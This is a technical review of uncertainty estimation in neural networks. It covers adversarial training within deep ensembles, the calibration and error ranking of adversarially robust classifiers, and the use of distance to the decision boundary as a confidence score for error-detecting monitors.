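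In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real regression datasets but drew the target values from known random functions with known noise, so they could compute the correct amount of each uncertainty. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for knowledge uncertainty. When knowledge uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible functions, a deep ensemble's estimates of the two uncertainties were slightly less correlated with each other than the true values were, and Monte Carlo dropout's estimates were slightly more correlated. Excess correlation was thus a smaller problem than earlier work had suggested. A bigger problem was that every method's estimates of knowledge uncertainty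 tracked this spread more closely than they tracked the expected excess error, because disagreement between networks does not reveal a mistake they all share. These results are for regression, and classifiers may behave differently.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with two separately trained outputs, one that predicts the model's own error and one that predicts persistent disagreement about the label. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without hurting predictions, but it requires training data that record how ambiguous each label is. Having two estimates helped little with the standard methods that Paplhám and colleagues tested. On the two datasets where risk and excess loss clearly ordered the inputs differently, the best weighted sum of a method's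 two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone.

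## What does adversarial training add to an ensemble of probabilistic networks?

The deep-ensembles recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trains each network on a proper scoring rule, adds adversarial training, and averages several networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced adversarial training in 2014 to make classifiers harder to fool. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it instead to make the predicted probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. As far as they knew, nobody had yet examined its effect on uncertainty estimates.

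### The recipe

Each of the $M$ networks trains separately, in the following way:

1. Give the network random starting parameters $\theta$.
2. Draw a batch of training examples $(x,y)$ in random order.
3. For each example, use the gradient of this network's loss to build an FGSM example $x'$ with budget $\varepsilon$.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the sum of the clean and the adversarial loss, $\ell(\theta,x,y)+\ell(\theta,x',y)$.
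5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

To make a prediction, the system averages the $M$ networks' predictive distributions. The recommended settings are five networks and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 1% of the input range, which is 2.55 for pixels that run from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same budget for every input dimension, which works for pixels but not for a table with one column for age and another for income. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore set the budget separately for each dimension.

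The altered input $x'$ keeps the original label, on the assumption that such a small change doesn't affect the correct answer. Because $x'$ depends on the current parameters, the procedure recomputes it at every training step. It uses each network's own gradient to alter that network's inputs, not the gradient of the ensemble. Training therefore needs an additional gradient and a second input per example, but a monitor built on the finished networks runs no slower.

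All five networks train on the whole training set. Bagging, an older practice, trains each network on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in these experiments, and random starting values and random data order made the networks varied enough without it.

### Why training on altered inputs should smooth the predictions

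Adversarial training raises the probability of the correct label in a small neighbourhood of each training point, not only at the point itself. Ideally, it would do this in every direction, but if each of $D$ input dimensions can move up or down by $\varepsilon$, there are $2^D$ directions, or about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. FGSM instead picks one direction in which the loss is likely to rise.

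Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make this argument in words. A first-order expansion shows what it amounts to. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the loss by about $\sum_i\delta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial x_i$. FGSM sets $\delta_i$ to $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the $i$-th derivative, so every term in the sum is positive:

$$
\ell(\theta,x',y)\approx\ell(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}\right| .
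$$

The training loss in step 4 is therefore roughly twice the clean loss plus a penalty on the absolute input gradients. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, its derivative with respect to input $x_i$ is $-\frac1p\,\partial p/\partial x_i$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The penalty is large where $p$ changes quickly relative to its own size.

Logistic regression, the simplest probabilistic classifier, can serve as an example. It computes a score $z=w\cdot x$ and gives label 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With weights $(2,-1)$, input $(1,\,0.5)$ and true label 1, the score is 1.5, the probability is 0.818 and the loss is 0.201. The input gradient is $-(1-p)\,w=(-0.365,\,0.182)$, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives $(0.9,\,0.6)$. The score falls to 1.2, the probability falls to 0.769 and the loss rises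 to 0.263. The first-order formula gives a loss of $0.201+0.1\times(0.365+0.182)=0.256$. The difference of 0.007 comes from the curvature of the loss.

Random signs raise the loss much less than FGSM does, because their effects tend to cancel. Averaged over the four possible sign vectors in this example, the loss rises by 0.004 to 0.205, whereas FGSM raises it by 0.062. The gap is wider in high dimensions. If all 784 derivatives have the same size, a typical random sign vector changes the loss by about one twenty-eighth as much as FGSM does, and half the time it lowers the loss. Comparing the two experimentally can therefore show whether the direction matters or whether any noise would work as well.

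In this simple model, adversarial training restrains confidence only when some training points lie within the budget of the boundary. Suppose training multiplies both weights in the example by a common factor $k$. The altered input has a score of $1.2k$, which is still on the correct side, so both losses fall as $k$ grows and training pushes the probability towards 1, just as ordinary training does. But for an input closer to the boundary, at $(0.3,\,0.5)$, the clean score is 0.1 and the altered score is −0.2. The clean loss alone would still fall as $k$ grows, but the sum of the two losses rises, so training on this input shrinks the weights. A deep network has more freedom, since it can flatten its output around the training points and keep it steep between them. Still, the example suggests that a 1% budget may change very little on a dataset with well-separated classes.

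### A version that needs no labels

Miyato and colleagues had already proposed a related method, virtual adversarial training. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the change that most alters the network's own prediction, whatever the true label may be:

$$
\Delta x=\arg\max_{\Delta x}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x+\Delta x)\big),
$$

where $\Delta x$ has a limited size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training then reduces the divergence between the prediction at $x$ and the prediction at the altered point. In the logistic example, moving to $(0.9,\,0.6)$ gives a divergence of 0.0071, and moving the same distance the other way, to $(1.1,\,0.4)$, gives 0.0063. The method picks the first, but only by a narrow margin, because a rise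 in the probability of the correct label counts as a change too. Ordinary adversarial training would never pick the second move, since it lowers the loss.

FGSM cannot find this direction in one step because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the unchanged input. The gradient there is also zero, so FGSM has no sign to follow. A search has to use the divergence's curvature or start from a slightly perturbed input.

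Virtual adversarial training can use unlabelled data, and Miyato and colleagues showed that it helps a classifier learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It also affects confidence differently from ordinary adversarial training. Suppose an image is ambiguous and the network assigns its two plausible classes 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the predictions for that image and similar ones towards whichever label the training set contains, while virtual adversarial training only pushes the predictions for similar images towards the same 0.6 and 0.4. It might therefore be the better choice for a monitor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested it for improving uncertainty estimates when labels are scarce, but they did not try it.

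### Regression: little help, and one clear loss

The first experiment in the deep-ensembles paper is a one-dimensional toy problem with 20 training points from $y=x^3$, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted the predictions of four versions: five networks trained on squared error, one network with a learned variance, the same network with adversarial training, and an ensemble of five. The plots showed that learning the variance helps and that averaging helps, most of all far from the data, but neither result concerns adversarial training.

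They then tested small networks with one hidden layer on ten public regression datasets, mainly comparing the deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method. The deep ensemble had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than dropout on eight of the ten datasets and was within 0.02 of it on the other two. On some datasets its predicted means were less accurate, which the researchers attributed to training on likelihood instead of squared error. According to the appendix, each deep ensemble in this comparison consisted of five networks trained without adversarial examples, so adversarial training did not contribute to the good regression results that helped make the method popular.

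The appendix also takes the recipe apart. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | One network, learned variance, adversarial training | Five networks, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
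| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion plant | −5.68 | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Learning the variance makes by far the largest difference on most of these datasets. The squared-error networks are overconfident. On an eighth dataset, where the task is to predict songs' release years, their 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values. Averaging five networks gives a further modest gain on nearly all the datasets. Adversarial training changes almost nothing on six of the seven datasets, with the most favourable result on energy, and it worsens the result on the naval data by 1.57 nats. The researchers conclude that it "does not significantly help on these benchmarks".

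They do not discuss the naval result. A likely cause is the rule that an altered input keeps its label. A digit shifted by 1% is still the same digit, but in regression the correct target usually moves a little when the inputs move, so the retained label is slightly wrong. This small error hardly matters on noisy data. The naval data seem to contain almost no noise, because the squared-error ensemble, whose spread leaves noise out, did as well there as the networks with a learned variance. A network trained on slightly wrong labels has to predict a larger variance to cover the errors. If the predicted variance matches the errors in both cases, a loss of 1.57 nats corresponds to a standard deviation nearly five times as large.

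### Classification: MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet

The best evidence for the adversarial step comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units and compared four methods as the number of networks grew: a plain ensemble, an ensemble with adversarial training, an ensemble trained on inputs shifted by a random sign vector, and Monte Carlo dropout. Adversarial training lowered the classification error, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score at every ensemble size. It also worked better than the random shifts, so the direction of the shift matters, as expected from the first-order formula. Networks with two hidden layers and convolutional networks gave similar results.

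It is hard to tell what this result means for a monitor, because the networks also became more accurate and the experiment does not include AUROC or any other measure of error ranking.

On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, adversarial training helped a single convolutional network only slightly, and the benefit shrank as networks were added. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may not move the classification boundary much if the classes are well separated, but they do not know whether this is true of SVHN.

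That explanation accounts for the small effect with one network better than for the decline with more. Averaging may already reduce steepness, leaving less for a penalty on steepness to remove. The slope of an averaged probability is the average of the networks' slopes, so steep changes that differ from network to network partly cancel. If five networks have slopes of equal size in unrelated directions, their average is about 45% as steep. The paper does not test this explanation, and the MNIST gains at every ensemble size show that averaging does not always make the penalty redundant.

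On ImageNet, their largest dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had enough compute to test only the effect of averaging, so it remained unknown whether adversarial training would help at this scale. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, while the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and 0.789. Five networks thus gave almost 90% of the improvement in likelihood that ten gave.

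### Letters shown to a digit classifier

Two further experiments test confidence on inputs that have no correct label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters from the NotMNIST dataset. Since no digit is correct, the predicted probabilities should be spread out and their entropy high. As the ensemble grew, its entropy on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which still made near-certain predictions for some letters. With adversarial training, the most common entropy value rose slightly faster. The networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

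They repeated the test with networks trained on SVHN and shown CIFAR-10 objects, and with ImageNet networks trained only on dogs and shown everything else. Ensembles were again less certain about the unfamiliar images, but the researchers drew no conclusion about adversarial training from either test.

The other experiment resembles a real monitor. It mixes MNIST digits with letters, accepts a prediction only if the largest averaged probability reaches a threshold, and plots the accuracy of the accepted predictions against that threshold. Every letter counts as an error. Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds because it labelled many letters as digits with high confidence. Deep ensembles did much better. Digit classifiers of this kind make few mistakes on digits, so most of the errors are letters. The curve therefore mainly measures how well the ensemble rejects unfamiliar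 inputs, and is weak evidence of how well it detects its mistakes on hard digits.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mark adversarial training as optional in their algorithm and conclude that it helps on some datasets for some metrics. They are more definite about ensembles, reporting that even five networks significantly improved the uncertainty estimates in all their cases.

### Later users mostly dropped the step

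*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that did most to establish deep ensembles, did not use adversarial training. Its ensembles consisted of ten networks, each trained independently on the whole dataset from random starting values. Balaji Lakshminarayanan was one of the researchers, so the team must have known that ensembles could be combined with adversarial training.

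"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" compared seven methods on images, text and online advertisements as the test data became less like the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. On the distorted CIFAR-10 images, the median Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.299 for the ensemble, 0.349 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.425 for a single network. On ImageNet the ensemble was again best at 0.667, but the single network scored better than dropout, at 0.733 against 0.754. Ensembles did best on most measures, although variational inference did better on shifted MNIST digits.

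Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it had more parameters. Under medium to strong distortion, single networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones. Five networks were enough to get most of the gain from larger ensembles. These results show that a deep ensemble can do well without adversarial examples, but not whether the examples would have improved it further, because the study didn't test a version trained with them.

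By 2025 and 2026, the usual definition of a deep ensemble left out adversarial training. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes it as common practice for the members to differ only in their starting values and the order of the training data. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which pairs a large network with a small one, gives much the same definition but averages logits instead of probabilities. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* mentions likelihood training, random starts and averaging. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a study of out-of-distribution detection, used five 18-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds.

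People now use the name "deep ensemble" even for methods that also leave out the first step. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the "deep ensemble" is five networks trained on squared error, the older method that the original paper argued against. When a deep ensemble does badly in a comparison, it helps to first check which version the researchers trained.

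Recent ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, focus on components other than adversarial training. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) separately varies the number of networks, an added block in the architecture and the calibration of the outputs. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* examines weight decay (a penalty on large weights), temperature scaling and early stopping. Both studies treat the ensemble as complete without adversarial examples, so they provide no evidence that adversarial training is useless.

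A few studies kept the adversarial step. *Data-SUITE* (2022), which looks for unusual examples within a dataset, lists FGSM perturbations among the important features of deep ensembles. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) compared prediction intervals on ten regression datasets. It followed the original settings closely, with five networks and a perturbation size of 0.01 times the range of each input. On two datasets with a few extreme target values, the ensemble's intervals were about a hundred times wider than those of most other methods. A dropout model with a learned variance had the same problem, so the cause is probably the learned variance rather than the adversarial step. None of the eight models is an ensemble without the adversarial step, so the study doesn't measure its effect either.

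### A direct comparison

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the most informative test in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, training regression ensembles of four networks with and without the FGSM step. They chose the perturbation budget by likelihood on held-out data, from values that included 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. None of the listed values is zero, so the tuning may not have included the option of turning the step off where it did harm.

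On nine public datasets, most of them also in the original paper, they removed the examples with the highest 5% of target values and used them as an unfamiliar test set. On familiar data, adversarial training improved the negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets. Most of the improvements were small, between 0.004 and 0.09. The largest, 0.27, was on a wine-quality dataset where the plain ensemble's results varied widely from run to run. On the naval data, the score worsened by 1.22, from −2.735 to −1.513, which is more than twice the seven improvements combined. On the unfamiliar test sets, adversarial training helped on five datasets and hurt on four, with the naval data again by far the worst.

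Two research groups found the same large failure on the same dataset. The second result also seems to conflict with the deep-ensembles paper, in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that adversarial training made no clear difference to an ensemble of five. The two experiments used different budgets and amounts of training data, which may explain the disagreement.

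Jain and colleagues also trained networks on 38 datasets that record how strongly a protein binds to short DNA sequences, with only 300 training examples for each. Adversarial training improved the average score (lower is better) from −0.427 to −0.431 on familiar sequences, and from 0.749 to 0.744 on the sequences with the strongest binding, which the networks had not seen.

Adversarial training keeps each network's predictions steady near the training data. Jain and colleagues' own method instead draws random inputs from the whole input range and rewards the networks for disagreeing there, so that the ensemble does not appear certain in regions without training data. One variant uses a gradient step like FGSM's to move a random input in the direction that lowers the disagreement, then rewards disagreement at the new point. FGSM searches for a nearby input with a high loss, whereas this variant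 searches for a possibly distant input on which the networks agree without good reason. Across the nine public datasets, this variant had the best average rank on the unfamiliar test sets.

The two approaches were compared on a harder task, estimating age from 2,000 photographs of men. The oldest tenth of the men were held out as unfamiliar cases. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood over 20 runs.

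| Method | Familiar ages | Oldest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | −0.219 | 1.310 |
| With adversarial training | −0.242 | 1.235 |
| With rewarded disagreement | −0.231 | 1.129 |
| With rewarded disagreement and a gradient step | −0.231 | 1.155 |

Adversarial training was best on familiar ages, but both versions of rewarded disagreement beat it on the oldest people. This pattern fits the smoothing argument, which applies only near the training data. Given the spread between runs, adversarial training's gain over the plain ensemble is unlikely to be chance on familiar ages, but could well be chance on the oldest people. The gain on familiar ages is small, at 0.023 nats, which means that the ensemble gave the true age a probability density about 2% higher on (geometric) average.

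## Does a network trained to resist adversarial examples give more trustworthy confidence?

The deep-ensembles recipe uses adversarial examples sparingly, with one gradient step, a budget of 1% of the input range, and equal weight for the clean inputs. A network that has to withstand a real attacker needs much harsher training. Standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss:

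$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].
$$

The inner maximization searches for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that altered input. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum, and a ten-step search takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM. The formula counts only the loss at the worst point in the neighbourhood and has no separate term for the clean input, so being more confident about the original image than about its worst neighbour does not reduce the training loss.

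The usual perturbation budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel range. Adversarial training at this budget lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained a 34-layer network this way on CIFAR-10. With simple data augmentation, it classified 85.1% of clean test images correctly, and 51.6% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. The ordinary network in Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 experiment classified 95% of the clean images correctly.

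### Why the confidence falls

Suppose two training inputs lie 0.06 apart on a line, at 0 and 0.06, with opposite labels A and B. With a budget of 0.04, the first input's neighbourhood runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.02 to 0.10. They overlap between 0.02 and 0.04. Let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns to A at some point in the overlap. The first input's worst-case loss is then at least $-\log p$, and the second's is at least $-\log(1-p)$. Together they come to at least

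$$
-\log p-\log(1-p)=-\log\big[p(1-p)\big]\ \ge\ 2\log 2\approx1.386,
$$

with equality only at $p=\tfrac12$.

The true class probabilities do not appear in this calculation. Even if the true boundary lies at 0.03 and every expert would call the point at 0.025 an A, the training loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 there. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that true probabilities minimize the expected loss, but only if each label is drawn from the true probabilities at the input the network sees. Adversarial training instead copies the label from a nearby training input. If the neighbourhoods of nine A inputs and one B input share the same overlap, the loss there is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 0.9, which reflects the mix of nearby training labels and may be far from the true probability.

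The overlap argument still allows certainty at the two training inputs, because both lie outside the overlap. But the network's output would have to change abruptly, and a logistic model is not flexible enough for that. As in the earlier logistic example, larger weights raise the loss on an altered input that crosses the boundary. With a budget of 0.04, both inputs can cross it and there is no clean loss to offset this effect, so the model assigns a probability of one half everywhere, but with a budget of 0.02, neither input can cross the boundary and confidence grows without limit.

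How much confidence the network loses therefore depends on how large the perturbation budget is relative to the distance between the classes, and on how flexible the network is. Deep networks are more flexible than the logistic model, but under a strong attack they still misclassify many altered images. The log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so training on these images lowers the network's confidence. In ordinary training, a large network eventually classifies nearly every training image correctly, so the penalty does little to limit its confidence.

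Lower confidence helps a monitor detect errors only if the drop is larger for wrong predictions than for right ones. This is plausible because both the overlaps and the errors should be most common near the boundary between classes.

### Easily attacked inputs are the overconfident ones

An early study of ordinary networks supports this expectation. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how small a change to each test image was enough to alter the network's prediction. They sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups, then compared accuracy with average confidence in each group. They repeated this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a different network for each.

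Both accuracy and confidence rose with the distance, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the easiest images to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. They also trained each network several times and found that the predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for easily attacked images, so the members of an ensemble would disagree most on those images.

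Their remedy, AR-AdaLS, uses attacks to find these images but does not train on the altered versions. It builds on label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's training target from 1. With smoothing strength $s$ and $Z$ classes, the correct class gets a target of $1-s+s/Z$ and every other class gets $s/Z$. For ten classes and $s=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the loss is no longer lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

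Ordinary label smoothing treats all images alike. AR-AdaLS sorts the training images into ten groups by how easily an attack succeeds against an ordinary network, and gives each group $r$ its own target $t_r$ for the correct class. After each pass through the training data, it updates the target using validation images (held-out data) from the matching group:

$$
t_r\leftarrow t_r-\alpha\,(\text{conf}_r-\text{acc}_r).
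$$

If the validation images in a group have an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.75, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers that group's target by 0.015. Overconfident groups get softer labels until their confidence matches their accuracy. Sorting the training images by the network's own confidence would not work, because a large network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of them.

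Qin and colleagues report that their method gave better calibration than earlier kinds of label smoothing, particularly on data that differ from the training set, and that applying it to ensembles improved calibration further. The method might also improve error ranking, since it lowers confidence most on the images that the network most often gets wrong, but better calibration alone does not establish that.

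Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, instead used uncertainty to decide which inputs to attack. They trained a network to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle from children's electrocardiograms. At each training iteration, they ran a 20-step PGD search on only the 30% of recordings whose predictions had the highest entropy. The search altered a compressed representation of each recording, and a second network rebuilt the signal from it, so that the altered heartbeat still looked plausible.

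The method helped most when data were scarce. Yang and colleagues trained on 10% of their 124,265 recordings and examined results for patients with pacemakers, whose signals are unusually hard to interpret. AUROC for severe dysfunction rose from 0.59 with ordinary training to 0.67, close to the 0.69 that ordinary training reached with all the data. Attacking every recording instead of only the uncertain ones gave 0.65, and the two confidence intervals overlap. With the full training set, adversarial training made little difference.

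AUROC here measures how well the network separates sick patients from healthy ones, so the study shows better diagnosis but does not test error detection. This kind of training could plausibly make the network less confident in borderline cases, which would help a monitor flag errors, but it could equally make the network more confident in cases it still gets wrong.

### Robust networks against ordinary ones

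Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison with ordinary training in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. They compared the softmax confidence of both groups on clean images, images altered by PGD, and images altered by Squares, an attack that makes random changes without using the network's gradients.

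The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong predictions, but usually also in their right ones. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 0.19 for robust networks and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The second figure is too large to be the usual expected calibration error, which is at most 0.1 for an overconfident network that gets nine in ten images right, because confidence cannot exceed 1. Grabinski and colleagues give a general formula with an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent would produce a value close to the largest gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the average gap. That may explain the figures, but their size is hard to interpret in any case.

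Error ranking changed much less. On clean CIFAR images, the average ROC curves of robust and ordinary networks were very similar. On ImageNet, where only a few robust networks were available, the ordinary network separated its right and wrong predictions best. The robust networks had a clear advantage under PGD, which made ordinary networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For corrupted images and Squares, the paper's results section reports an advantage for the robust networks, but its discussion states that both kinds detect errors equally well.

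The comparison is confounded because many of the robust networks had additional training data and their ordinary counterparts did not. Architecture also mattered. Among adversarially trained networks, a different way of shrinking the internal image representation gave the best error ranking under attack and left ranking on clean images about the same. Two of the robust networks and two ordinary ones had far lower confidence than the rest because of how their architectures scale or combine outputs. These four were underconfident when right and about as confident when wrong, so their confidence would not help a monitor detect errors.

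Adversarial training does not always lower a network's confidence. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes text classifiers, tested on film reviews, that became far more confident after certain kinds of adversarial training. One cause was a step that normalizes gradients during training. Part of these classifiers' apparent robustness was an illusion, because their extreme confidence disrupted the attack's search, which relies on small changes in the probabilities. Rescaling an ordinary classifier's logits produced the same appearance of robustness. Rescaling never changes the predicted class, so any altered text that fools the original classifier also fools the rescaled one. Anyone who adds a monitor to a robust network should therefore check the network's confidence directly.

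### A more robust network can rank its errors worse

Sournac and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison of adversarial training methods to provide baselines for their own new method. They trained two network sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six existing methods, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. They tested the networks on clean images, images under AutoAttack, and images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They rejected predictions whose probabilities had high entropy.

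The best-known result compares standard adversarial training with IKL-AT, a 2024 method that trains on clean images while penalizing differences between the predictions for clean and altered versions. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images rose from 68.05% with standard adversarial training to 69.90% with IKL-AT. But AUGRC, the measure of silent failures, worsened from 7.85 to 8.00 (values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better).

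The difference of 0.15 is small, and IKL-AT had a better AUGRC with two of the four kinds of augmentation and a worse one with the other two. The supplement also reports AUROC, which measures ranking separately from accuracy and gives a much clearer result. The table averages the supplement's results over the four augmentations, with AUROC also in per cent.

| Test images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
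|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard | 84.5 | 85.1 | 3.2 |
| Clean | IKL-AT | 84.0 | 78.7 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted | Standard | 76.0 | 83.6 | 5.9 |
| Corrupted | IKL-AT | 76.3 | 77.0 | 7.0 |
| AutoAttack | Standard | 51.6 | 96.7 | 12.5 |
| AutoAttack | IKL-AT | 55.8 | 91.6 | 11.8 |

IKL-AT ranks its errors five to seven points worse on all three kinds of images. Accuracy barely differs on clean and corrupted images, so the worse ranking leads directly to more silent failures. On attacked images, IKL-AT makes so many fewer errors that its AUGRC is better despite the worse ranking. The average of 8.00 combines a worse result on clean images with a better one on attacked images.

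The ranking result holds up well elsewhere in the benchmark. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, IKL-AT's AUROC on clean images was seven to ten points lower than standard training's. With the larger network, standard training ranked errors on clean CIFAR-10 images best of the six methods under every augmentation. It also ranked errors better than IKL-AT on CIFAR-100, but IKL-AT's higher accuracy outweighed that advantage. With simple augmentation, standard training had a clean accuracy of 60.6%, an AUROC of 82.8% and an AUGRC of 11.9, compared with 65.1%, 80.7% and 10.5 for IKL-AT. A developer choosing between these two networks for CIFAR-100 should take IKL-AT, although its confidence is worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions.

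The AUROC values under AutoAttack look too high, since detecting errors should not be easier on attacked images than on clean ones. AutoAttack's usual implementation returns the original image whenever all its attacks fail, so right predictions probably come from clean images and wrong ones from altered images, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Results for PGD with 100 steps support this explanation. PGD is the weaker attack and should cause fewer errors, yet the AUGRC of standard training with one augmentation rose from 12.2 under AutoAttack to 15.5 under PGD. If accuracy under PGD was at least as high as under AutoAttack, the formula for AUGRC implies an AUROC of at most 84% under PGD, compared with 97% under AutoAttack.

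Even in this favorable test, a monitor would have to reject most attacked images. Sournac and colleagues calculated how many inputs a system could answer under AutoAttack if at most 5% of its answers were allowed to be wrong. The coverage was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, three strong methods in the benchmark. They conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack, although their supplement reports AUROC values above 90% for these networks in the same test. Coverage is low in large part because about half of the predictions are wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have allowed only 53% to 58%.

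All six methods are forms of adversarial training, so the main table does not show whether a monitor would do better with an ordinary network. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on the same clean CIFAR-10 test set allow a rough comparison. Their network's accuracy of 95% and AUROC of 93% correspond to an AUGRC of about 0.45. The best value among the six methods on clean CIFAR-10 images was 2.47, more than five times as high. The networks, the training and the confidence scores all differ, so the exact ratio means little.

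Lower accuracy accounts for much of that gap. If the network with standard adversarial training had matched the older network's AUROC of 93%, its AUGRC would still have been about 2.1, because it misclassifies three times as many images. The paired networks of Grabinski and colleagues are better evidence on ranking alone, and adversarial training made little difference to their ranking on clean CIFAR images. A monitor that receives mostly clean images would therefore let more errors through with a robust network, even though that network is less overconfident.

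## Can the distance to the decision boundary reveal a misclassification?

A monitor can also use an adversarial perturbation at runtime, as a measuring tool. It looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, and uses the size of that change as the confidence score. This size is the robust radius:

$$
r(x)=\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x).
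$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The definition does not use the true label, so a monitor can estimate the radius of any input.

The idea comes from older work on classifiers. Support vector machines maximize the smallest distance between their boundary and any training point. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead averages the distance over all points to rate a classifier's robustness. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) use the distance to decide whether to trust a single prediction.

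Wrong predictions should lie closer to the boundary because a good network's boundary is only slightly misplaced. Suppose the true boundary between two classes on a line is at 0.50 and the network's is at 0.53. Every error then lies between the two boundaries, at most 0.03 from the network's, while correct predictions can be at any distance. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with distance on all three of their datasets, and Yan and Weng found smaller radii for wrong predictions in three types of network. But a mislabelled image, or one that strongly resembles the wrong class, can lie far inside the wrong region and so have a large radius.

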